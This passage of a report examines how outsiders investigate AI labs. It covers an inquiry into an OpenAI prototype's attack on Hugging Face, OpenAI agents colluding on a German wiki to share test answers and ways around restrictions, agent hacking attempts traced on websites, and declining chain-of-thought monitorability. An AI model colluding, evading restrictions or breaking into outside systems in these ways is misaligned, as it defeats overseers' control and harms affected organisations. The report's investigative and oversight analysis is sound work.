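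The investigators also could not question the prototype, the main model in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but it meant that the investigators could only read what the prototype had done. They could not change the instructions or the test to see whether it would still behave the same way.

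The choice of dates affected even the questions OpenAI had allowed. Agents had broken into more of OpenAI's systems between 13 and 19 July, and might have been able to alter the message board before the company copied it on 20 July. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those days to check.

They were also short of time. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but for several of these they couldn't read much of the resulting analysis.

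### Whether it set a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues have good grounds for calling the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI let them investigate while its own inquiry was still going on, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice invited them back when they found gaps. It also let them publish an account of the agents' motives that differed from the one it had given the public in July.

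In a footnote, they also disclose that METR's work depends on good relations with companies. They were aware that they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The disclosure is to their credit, but a reader cannot tell which passages would have been harsher otherwise.

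Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the labs to hold them to account, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside from an audit. Gyges writes about Anthropic, but the argument applies equally to OpenAI.

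The charge that the investigators were too close to OpenAI is hard to reconcile with what they did in August. They tested the company's data, found most of the relevant activity missing and told the company so. The point about authority is more serious. If OpenAI had refused the second and third visits, the investigators could have published a weaker report that listed its limitations, but they could not have obtained the missing transcripts. The investigation is a good model of how to test a lab's records and disclose what remains uncertain, but it would set a poor precedent if other labs cited it to justify keeping their own decisions out of scope.

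### What a fuller investigation would involve

According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposes that labs log incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. Researchers would establish what happened and then look for the root cause, including whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful results, had encouraged the behaviour. They would also assess whether the lab's planned remedy would reliably fix the cause.

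A full investigation would need far more access than OpenAI gave. Researchers would run the models involved, recreate similar situations, and search the training data to find out how often the same behaviour had appeared there. In the most thorough version, the lab would remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

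The Hugging Face investigation was the narrower kind. It answered most of METR's questions about what happened but did not address the root cause, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the last question requires running the prototype or a very similar model.

Air accident investigation is a useful comparison because airlines and manufacturers, like AI labs, hold much of the expertise. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally runs the inquiry, whose sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, an independent federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), runs these inquiries. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part. They may send engineers but not lawyers, and they can propose findings, but the NTSB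 writes the report.

The NTSB can also issue subpoenas and look as far back as it needs to. An airline could not limit it to the final flight and withhold the maintenance records, but OpenAI did roughly that by excluding May and most of June. The NTSB generally publishes a preliminary report within about a month and takes a year or more to finish the final one, so the public gets early facts and knows they are incomplete.

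Air accident investigators also withhold some material, since US law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit sound recordings. But Congress made that rule in advance for every airline, whereas OpenAI could decide what to remove after reading a draft about itself.

The comparison has its limits. A crashed aircraft carries recorders built to survive the crash, while the evidence of an AI incident is stored on computers that the agents may have tampered with. The NTSB also can only recommend changes, not order them. Still, METR depended on OpenAI's staff to explain the data much as the NTSB depends on a manufacturer's engineers, so working closely with a company does not by itself discredit an inquiry. But METR had no power to insist when it and OpenAI disagreed.

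### The promise of embedded evaluators

All the investigators' work at OpenAI came after the attack. An embedded evaluator works inside a lab for a long period instead of visiting for one test, and so might notice trouble before it becomes an incident. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in an essay to giving such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

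Amodei compared embedding evaluators in labs to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a lab can remove an embedded evaluator, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors, who act for a regulator with legal powers.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it has an interest in maintaining the partnership.

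Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the team has six people and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may tell them almost anything except users' data, legal matters and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, and may ask for redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. These terms are considerably better than those METR had at OpenAI in August, when OpenAI could remove anything not already public. METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems.

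OpenAI took longer. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers it dismissed in October, later wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. On 16 November, it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

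The table shows what the evaluators with published terms will do at each company.

| Evaluator | Lab | Subject | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Levels of risk, incidents and safety practices | Published by METR, with redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports, with redactions of confidential information |
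| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; separately, the systems that monitor models | Public after redaction |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception | Public after redaction |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, has the most detailed public terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months. The team's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is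 unfavourable.

Investigators face stricter limits on conversation than an employee would. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the Apollo team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with an employee who approaches it without OpenAI's approval. The team can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

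Such access could have helped before the attack. An evaluator who could read internal messages, or talk freely with whoever came by, might have told the leaders handling July's security problem about the message board that another team had noticed in May. An evaluator restricted to one training run and a list of approved colleagues could easily have missed the message board.

Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's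 part looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of what it produces.

The programme still improves on the August investigation. Apollo will have four months instead of six days, and one of its two reports will cover whether training encourages models to undermine their controls, which is close to the question about causes that METR had to leave out. METR can set its own priorities within its chosen training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks. But Infobae reports that Transluce also plans to examine the company's own decisions in 2027, by studying how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

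By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had kept part of its promise with four. Both companies can still end the arrangements. Apollo's work should last until at least March 2027, and its reports will be a better test of OpenAI's terms than the announcement was.

### A checklist for judging an investigation

Readers of a report that outsiders wrote with a lab's permission can ask the following questions about it. The answers should be in the report, and missing answers are a reason to trust it less.

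1. Scope: who chose the questions, and do they cover the company's decisions as well as the model's behaviour? A list of excluded subjects is often the quickest way to find out what remains unknown.
2. Dates: does the period start before the first known warning and end after the last known effect? If the lab chose the dates, it should have given reasons that someone else can check.
3. Data: did the investigators select the records, or at least test a selection made by the lab? They should state what share of the activity they saw, whether they could run the models involved, and which AI systems, if any, did the reading for them.
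4. Interviews: could the investigators speak to anyone who was willing, without a manager present or a list of approved names? Staff who fear dismissal may say little even when the rules allow them to talk.
5. Time: did the investigators have enough time to check their early conclusions, and could they return if they found gaps? A fast report can be useful if it is clearly labelled as preliminary.
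6. Funding: who paid for the staff and the computing, and does the evaluator sell anything else to the lab? Free computing from a lab is less worrying than a fee, but readers should know its value.
7. Redaction: did the two sides agree in advance what the lab could remove? The investigators should be free to tell readers when a cut affects a conclusion.
8. Right to publish: can the lab block or delay the report, and may the investigators publicly describe any access it refused? If the lab can prevent publication altogether, the public may see only the reports that it likes.

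## Assessing a lab without its permission

Outsiders without an agreement with a lab can choose their own questions and timing, and the lab can't edit what they write. But they must rely on public material. Some look for traces that a lab's models leave on the internet. Others compare a lab's conduct with its written promises, or grade several labs against the same criteria.

### Tracing agents across the open web

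In late August 2026, a small group of researchers searched the internet for AI agents using websites they weren't supposed to use. The group included Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the forecast AI 2027. They found DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in the past decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which the group published on collusion.wiki on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the wiki to share answers to timed research questions and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The group removed personal information from the posts and put them online in searchable form so that others could check the analysis.

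The researchers first had to show that machines had written the posts. According to Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, they pointed to the superhuman speed of the activity and its focus on the kind of technical question that labs use to test models. They then used three clues to connect the agents to OpenAI:

1. About half of the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can choose a name, and other companies' models sometimes claim to be OpenAI's.
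2. Server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do a great many other companies.
3. The wiki publicly logs visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned only briefly in July.

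The best of these clues is that the agents stopped the day after OpenAI's staff visited. Another company's agents would have had no obvious reason to stop then. The wiki's moderator had also been deleting pages, but that probably doesn't explain why they stopped, because the agents had responded to the deletions by making backups and carrying on.

Before publication, OpenAI said it couldn't respond to a report that Reuters and the researchers had declined to show it. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also disputed the view of Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports that a day after publication, OpenAI admitted its agents had written to "several internet sites". The company called the episode misalignment, meaning that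 an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when.

It remains unclear when OpenAI learned of the message board. Von Arx and her colleagues infer from the visits that OpenAI discovered it in June. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that officials had learned of it "weeks ago" and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts could be true if the staff who visited in June did not tell senior managers, as happened when one team noticed the internal message board in May. An IP address can show that somebody at a company opened a page, but not what they understood or whom they told.

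### What the wiki added to the authorised investigation

The period that OpenAI set for METR and Redwood's investigation began on 26 June, four days after the agents largely stopped using the wiki. Anyone could examine activity before that date without OpenAI's permission. The researchers believe that a different group of agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, so their findings do not alter METR and Redwood's account of it.

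The wiki incident weakens the popular explanation that the agents misbehaved because OpenAI had told them to hack. The agents at Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, but those on the wiki were looking things up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, considers this definitive evidence that agents can start to collude on a completely harmless task. Von Arx goes further and doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. This is a guess, since OpenAI continued its tests despite several other warnings before the attack.

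Unlike METR and Redwood, Von Arx and her colleagues had only the posts, which gave them much less evidence of the agents' motives. They could not even tell whether OpenAI had been training the agents or testing them.

### Mistaken attribution

Other people soon went looking for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. He was sharing new finds within hours. He belongs to an online group called Swarmchasers, which soon counted at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, and the volunteers couldn't connect most of the sites to any company.

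Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* compared the work of six sets of investigators. Everyone Reuters spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than 10 additional sites, but their counts differed and Reuters could not verify each claim. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, counted 18.

The investigators' evidence also varied in quality. An identical string of data posted on two sites at about the same time is good evidence that the same agents used both, while a similar username is much weaker evidence. After 4 September, anyone could copy the published strings as a joke, so a match is weak evidence unless the site reliably shows that the string was posted before then.

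Researchers can reduce this problem by stating how sure they are of each finding. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) did this for the evaluator Transluce in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They found about 30,000 requests to a web security service that potentially came from agents, and sorted the evidence into higher and moderate confidence. They traced agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the episodes already known, but attributed only some of it to OpenAI's agents. Less than two months after publication, OpenAI named Transluce as one of its embedded evaluators, so an organisation that publishes uninvited research doesn't always lose its access.

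Even a website's owner can find it difficult to attribute activity to a lab's agents. *OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes a search for such activity by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. The foundation found edits, failed attempts to break into a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests. It believes OpenAI's agents were responsible and that the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no sign that the agents had coordinated on its sites or compromised its data. The foundation also complained about how much effort the investigation had taken, and most website owners have far fewer staff.

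Tracing can also miss a lot. The researchers noticed agents that used strange names and wrote thousands of posts, but they would probably have missed an agent that left one short note under an ordinary name.

### Comparing a lab's conduct with its promises

The safeguards a lab promises in its safety framework depend on how dangerous a model is. An outsider can check a release by finding the condition in the framework that triggers the safeguards, seeing whether the system card reports that the model met it, and looking for the promised safeguards.

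The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, assessed OpenAI without its permission when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research, and alleged that OpenAI had released it without them. SB 53, a California law, requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the group accused OpenAI of breaking it.

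OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, but it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect evidence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

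The Midas Project had the stronger argument about the text, because readers should be able to rely on what a safety framework says, and they can rely on it much less if a company can add a condition after a release. But the group could not show that the model was dangerous or that OpenAI had broken the rule knowingly. The Hugging Face attack later showed that OpenAI's agents could act independently for days, but it involved different models. Only the California Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, so a watchdog's legal conclusion remains an allegation until the state takes it to court.

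People who use this method can easily mistake an unclear promise for a broken one. They should quote the exact wording, ask the lab how it interprets it, and publish the answer alongside the accusation. They also can't use the method where the lab has promised nothing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered the events on the German wiki.

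### Reading the GPT-6 Astra system card

A system card can also worry experts when the lab hasn't broken any promise. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its tests found a substantial decline in how much the model's chain of thought revealed about possible misbehaviour. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers and outside experts warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Mowshowitz was "very concerned" about this, though he praised an essay on the subject by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

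The decline matters because labs use software to read the chain of thought and flag signs of trouble. Outside investigators also need the chain of thought, as METR and Redwood did in August. If a future model attacks someone and its reasoning is less informative, investigators may be able to establish what it did but not why.

Experts had asked for this kind of disclosure. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues urged developers to measure how well people can monitor the reasoning of the developers' models, and to publish the results in system cards. (Korbak and Balesni were later among the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.) OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting a result that made its new product look worse.

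Commentators can claim more than the result supports. Seetharaman and Satter wrote that Astra "could evade human monitoring", which may suggest that the model hides its reasoning on purpose. A model's written reasoning can also become less informative because the model needs fewer written steps to solve a problem. An outsider reading the system card can't tell these explanations apart without running further tests, and can't safely compare Astra with a rival's model unless both labs used the same test. A competitor that measured nothing might have escaped criticism because it would have had no result to report.

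### Grading the labs

The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is the best-known attempt to compare labs systematically. For the December 2025 edition, FLI's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents and a survey that some of the companies did not answer. Eight independent experts then graded each company in each area, and FLI averaged the grades.

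Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba received a D-. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people.

The experts considered whistleblowing under governance and accountability. FLI gave them evidence on whether a company had published its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy was, and how the company had treated people who spoke up. The evidence on treatment is essential because a company with an excellent policy can still punish whistleblowers. An assessor who read only OpenAI's policy would not learn about the dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and their colleague.

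A common objection to the index is that it rewards disclosure more than safety. A lab that tests carefully and publishes little will tend to score worse than one that publishes a long account of mediocre tests. Google DeepMind complained along these lines about an earlier edition, saying its safety work extended well beyond what the index captured. Events in 2026 give the objection some support. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest grades, and agents at both companies later broke into other organisations' systems. Companies with lower grades weren't necessarily safer, because they may have had similar incidents and not looked for them, or not told anyone.

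FLI reasonably answers that outsiders should not give credit for safety work they can't see, since otherwise every secretive company could claim to be careful. The index works best as a measure of how much reason a company has given the public to trust it. A reader who wants to know how likely a model is to cause harm should look at the evidence for the individual indicators, because several good policies can offset a serious failing in the average.

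### What silence can prove

Graders often have to decide what to conclude when a lab says nothing. In December 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with a system card that didn't mention any safety tests. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim wrote that the company did not appear to have done any before the release, but acknowledged that it might have run tests and kept the results private, and that outsiders had "no way to know".

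Strictly, the silence showed only that DeepSeek had not reported any tests in that document. How strongly it suggests that DeepSeek ran none depends on how often the lab would have published results if it had them. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab tested its model, and assumes that a lab without tests never claims to have done them. If the lab would publish its results nine times out of ten, silence lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would publish only one time in five, the chance is still about 44%.

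DeepSeek is closer to the second case. It had published safety results for an earlier model, R1, in a journal article in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. Hashim's conditional claim, that skipping the tests would be extremely irresponsible, is therefore sound. He has less support when he then writes of DeepSeek's "apparent negligence" and counts it as an argument for limiting China's access to chips.

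Hashim gives a good reason to care about the silence anyway. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, and users can easily remove the safeguards. Outsiders can test such a model themselves, but only after release, when the company can no longer take it back. He thought v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but a later model might be.

Outsiders can learn more from a lab's silence when someone has asked it a direct question. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the German wiki, and he calls this a cover-up. OpenAI has said that the activity on the wiki was unrelated to the attack and would not have belonged in a report about it. That could explain why OpenAI's technical report left out the wiki, but it is a poor explanation for leaving it out of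 its reply to Congress about other incidents.

### Legal risks and proposals to reduce them

Researchers who read public documents run fairly little legal risk in the United States. Those who test a lab's model without an agreement run more, because the terms of service often forbid bypassing safeguards, which a researcher may have to do to find out whether they work. The lab can close the researcher's account. It might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that prohibits breaking digital locks. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a model for bias or deception instead of a security flaw.

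Critics who never test a model can face legal pressure too. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and Encode as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk, saying it wanted to find out who was funding its critics. Both groups saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Whatever OpenAI intended, a small nonprofit has to spend time and money answering a subpoena.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a lab would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. Because criminals could claim to be researchers, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted organisations could vet applicants, or that labs could let an independent body review suspensions.

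*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of co-authors, covers what should happen after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes a standard report form for researchers and programmes at labs that accept reports of many kinds of flaw. It also proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company affected, because a method that defeats one lab's safeguards often works on another's. Software companies have used similar arrangements for years. A researcher usually tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing.

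These proposals would mainly help people who test models directly. Von Arx and her colleagues were reading a public website, so a promise from OpenAI not to close their accounts would have made little difference. It is less clear whether they should have warned OpenAI. The agents had stopped posting two months earlier, and OpenAI had already kept quiet about the episode, so a long delay would mostly have protected the company's reputation. A day or two would have been enough for OpenAI to point out factual errors. The other labs had a stronger claim to advance notice, because the published posts included ways around OpenAI's restrictions that might also work on their models. A coordination centre could have passed those details to the labs privately before the researchers put the data online.

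## Judging how much weight a public claim deserves

Most people who read about AI labs can't test a model or inspect a server log. In the autumn of 2026 they had to assess a researcher's fear of extinction, a former employee's essay on OpenAI's culture, an article that drew on two dozen unnamed sources, and a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. Readers can still tell well-supported claims from weak ones by breaking each statement into parts and asking the same few questions about each.

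### Taking a statement apart

Claims change as people repeat them, so it helps to start with the exact words. In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express later attributed a warning with the same figure to Anthropic itself. An official warning would be a much bigger admission than one employee's opinion. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a campaign against AI, gave the figure as 10% rather than more than 10%.

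Most statements mix facts the speaker observed, an interpretation of those facts, and a forecast. David Robinson's resignation essay has all three. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, which is a fact. His view that the company takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" is an interpretation. He also asks readers to imagine rogue agents holding hospital computers to ransom, which is a forecast, or at least a description of what he fears.

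For each part, a reader can then ask:

1. Was the speaker placed to know it? Someone who ran a test knows more about it than someone who heard about it at lunch.
2. Can anyone check it? A claim with a date, a model and a named document is easier to refute, so a careful liar would avoid making one.
3. Who corroborates it independently? A second person counts for much less if they learned it from the first.
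4. What does the speaker gain or lose by saying it? People seldom invent claims that cost them money or friends, though they may still be mistaken.

Robinson saw OpenAI prepare a dozen launches, so his interpretation deserves attention. But his job gave him no special knowledge of how hospitals protect their computers, so a reader can accept the first part of his essay without accepting the last.

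### An example with numbers

Suppose an insider at a lab tells a reporter that managers ran a dangerous test with the monitoring switched off. Before hearing this, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab did such a thing, or odds of 1 to 4.

To update the odds, the reader multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Insiders occasionally misread a screen or hold a grudge, but they are more likely to speak up if a failure is real than if it isn't. The reader estimates a ratio of 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%.

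A second insider then tells the same story, which she heard from the first. She would probably repeat it whether or not he was right, but her report still adds a little, because she knows him and might not pass on a story from a colleague she considered unreliable. The reader gives her report a ratio of 1.1.

Finally, the reporter obtains a log in which monitoring stops at 22:10 and resumes at 07:05. The first insider supplied it, so the reader has to consider forgery. But forging a log is harder than misremembering a night shift, and the lab could expose a fake by producing the original, so the reader chooses a ratio of 20.

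| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| First insider | 6 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| Second insider, repeating the first | 1.1 | 6.6 to 4 | 62% |
| Log | 20 | 132 to 4 | 97% |

If the second insider had seen the blank monitoring screen herself and had not discussed it with the first, her report would also have deserved a ratio of 6. The odds would have reached 36 to 4, or 90%, before anyone produced a log. A reader who counts the people making a claim without asking how each of them learned of it will therefore believe the claim far too strongly.

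If the lab often switched to a backup monitor at night, a safe test could have produced the same log. The log's ratio might then be only 5, and the final probability about 89%. All of these ratios are guesses. Another reader could reasonably give the first insider 3 or 10, but a high number for the second would be hard to defend.

### How many witnesses two dozen sources make

Mills based her Axios article about dangerous unreleased models on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates", some of whom worked outside the labs. Treating them as 24 independent observers would make readers surer of the claim than they should be of anything in a news article. Even if the claim being true only doubled the chance of each report, the 24 reports together would multiply the odds that it was true by nearly 17 million.

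Now suppose that all 24 were relying on the same three test results, which they had read in a memo or heard about from colleagues. The reader then has three observations, which together multiply the odds by 8. Odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

Survey statisticians use a formula for a similar problem. If the errors of *n* sources have an average correlation of *r*, the sources carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Twenty-four sources are then equivalent to about seven independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about three if it is 0.3. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI researchers, but they do talk to one another. The Irish Times describes staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussing the dangers in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Employees of rival labs also met after the Hugging Face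 attack to decide what to do, so a source at OpenAI and a source at Anthropic may be recalling the same conversation.

Several news reports can likewise share one source. The Irish Times article and Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, which appeared in Business Standard, are versions of one New York Times story and rest on the same interviews. IBTimes UK followed the Axios article with a remark by Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, who said attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June. Some of those people could be the ones who spoke to Axios.

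The number of sources is better evidence that some staff are frightened, because each employee knows first-hand whether they are afraid. But two dozen people who chose to speak to a reporter can't show what most of their colleagues think.

Outsiders can check another of the sources' claims, that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. Mills points to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, which an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians can examine the proof without trusting anyone at Anthropic, but even a valid proof wouldn't show whether the company can control the model.

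### Research on fraud and internal hotlines

Economists have studied who exposes wrongdoing in other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. Further filtering left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron. For each one, they searched roughly 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it.

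Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim 15 to 30% of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of the employees who did, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure, or seen their responsibilities change significantly. An accusation so likely to hurt the accuser is probably sincere.

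The study doesn't show how often such accusations are right. It includes only cases that ended in a substantial settlement or the company's bankruptcy, so it leaves out employees who accused innocent companies. Estimating a likelihood ratio for an insider's report also requires data on those false alarms. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues came closer to answering this question when they found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government led to more detection without more frivolous lawsuits.

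A well-known insider may be adding details to a story that somebody else began. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but the economist Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because its reporting had already started the scandal.

Internal complaints have been harder to study because companies keep them private. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, got around this by using data from a company that runs reporting systems for other companies. Their study of nearly two million reports linked heavier use of internal channels with fewer and smaller government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the same researchers explain that a high number of reports may mean that managers want to hear about problems, not necessarily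 that the company has more of them.

An article republished by NAVEX (2018) describes executives whose stated goal was to receive no reports, which is easy to achieve by not telling staff about the reporting system. It also cites a survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. So if a newspaper reported that an AI lab's employees had filed 200 safety complaints in a year, the number alone would be poor evidence of danger, and a lab with no complaints might deserve more suspicion.

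Welch also reports, in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, that second-hand reports turned out to be more credible than people had assumed. This may seem to contradict the low ratio for the second insider in the example. But her report added little because the reader had already heard from the first. If he had kept quiet, her second-hand account would have been the reader's only evidence and could have deserved a ratio of 4 or 5. (NAVEX supplied the researchers' data and sells reporting systems, so it benefits from the conclusion that companies should take such reports seriously.)

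These findings apply best to claims about what a lab has already done. An employee who says that a system card misreports a test can compare the document with what happened, much as an accountant who finds a false invoice can. Even then, the findings apply less directly to AI, because there are only a handful of leading labs, their staff know one another, and no one has a collection of 216 settled cases of AI misconduct from which to estimate how often insiders are right.

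The research is much less useful for judging forecasts. An accountant can recognize a false invoice after seeing many honest ones, but no one has ever seen an AI system that is smarter than people in every field. Researchers can also roughly check fraud claims against share prices, which fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the disclosure in Dyck and colleagues' sample. They cannot use share prices to confirm a prediction about a model that does not exist yet.

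### What each side gains

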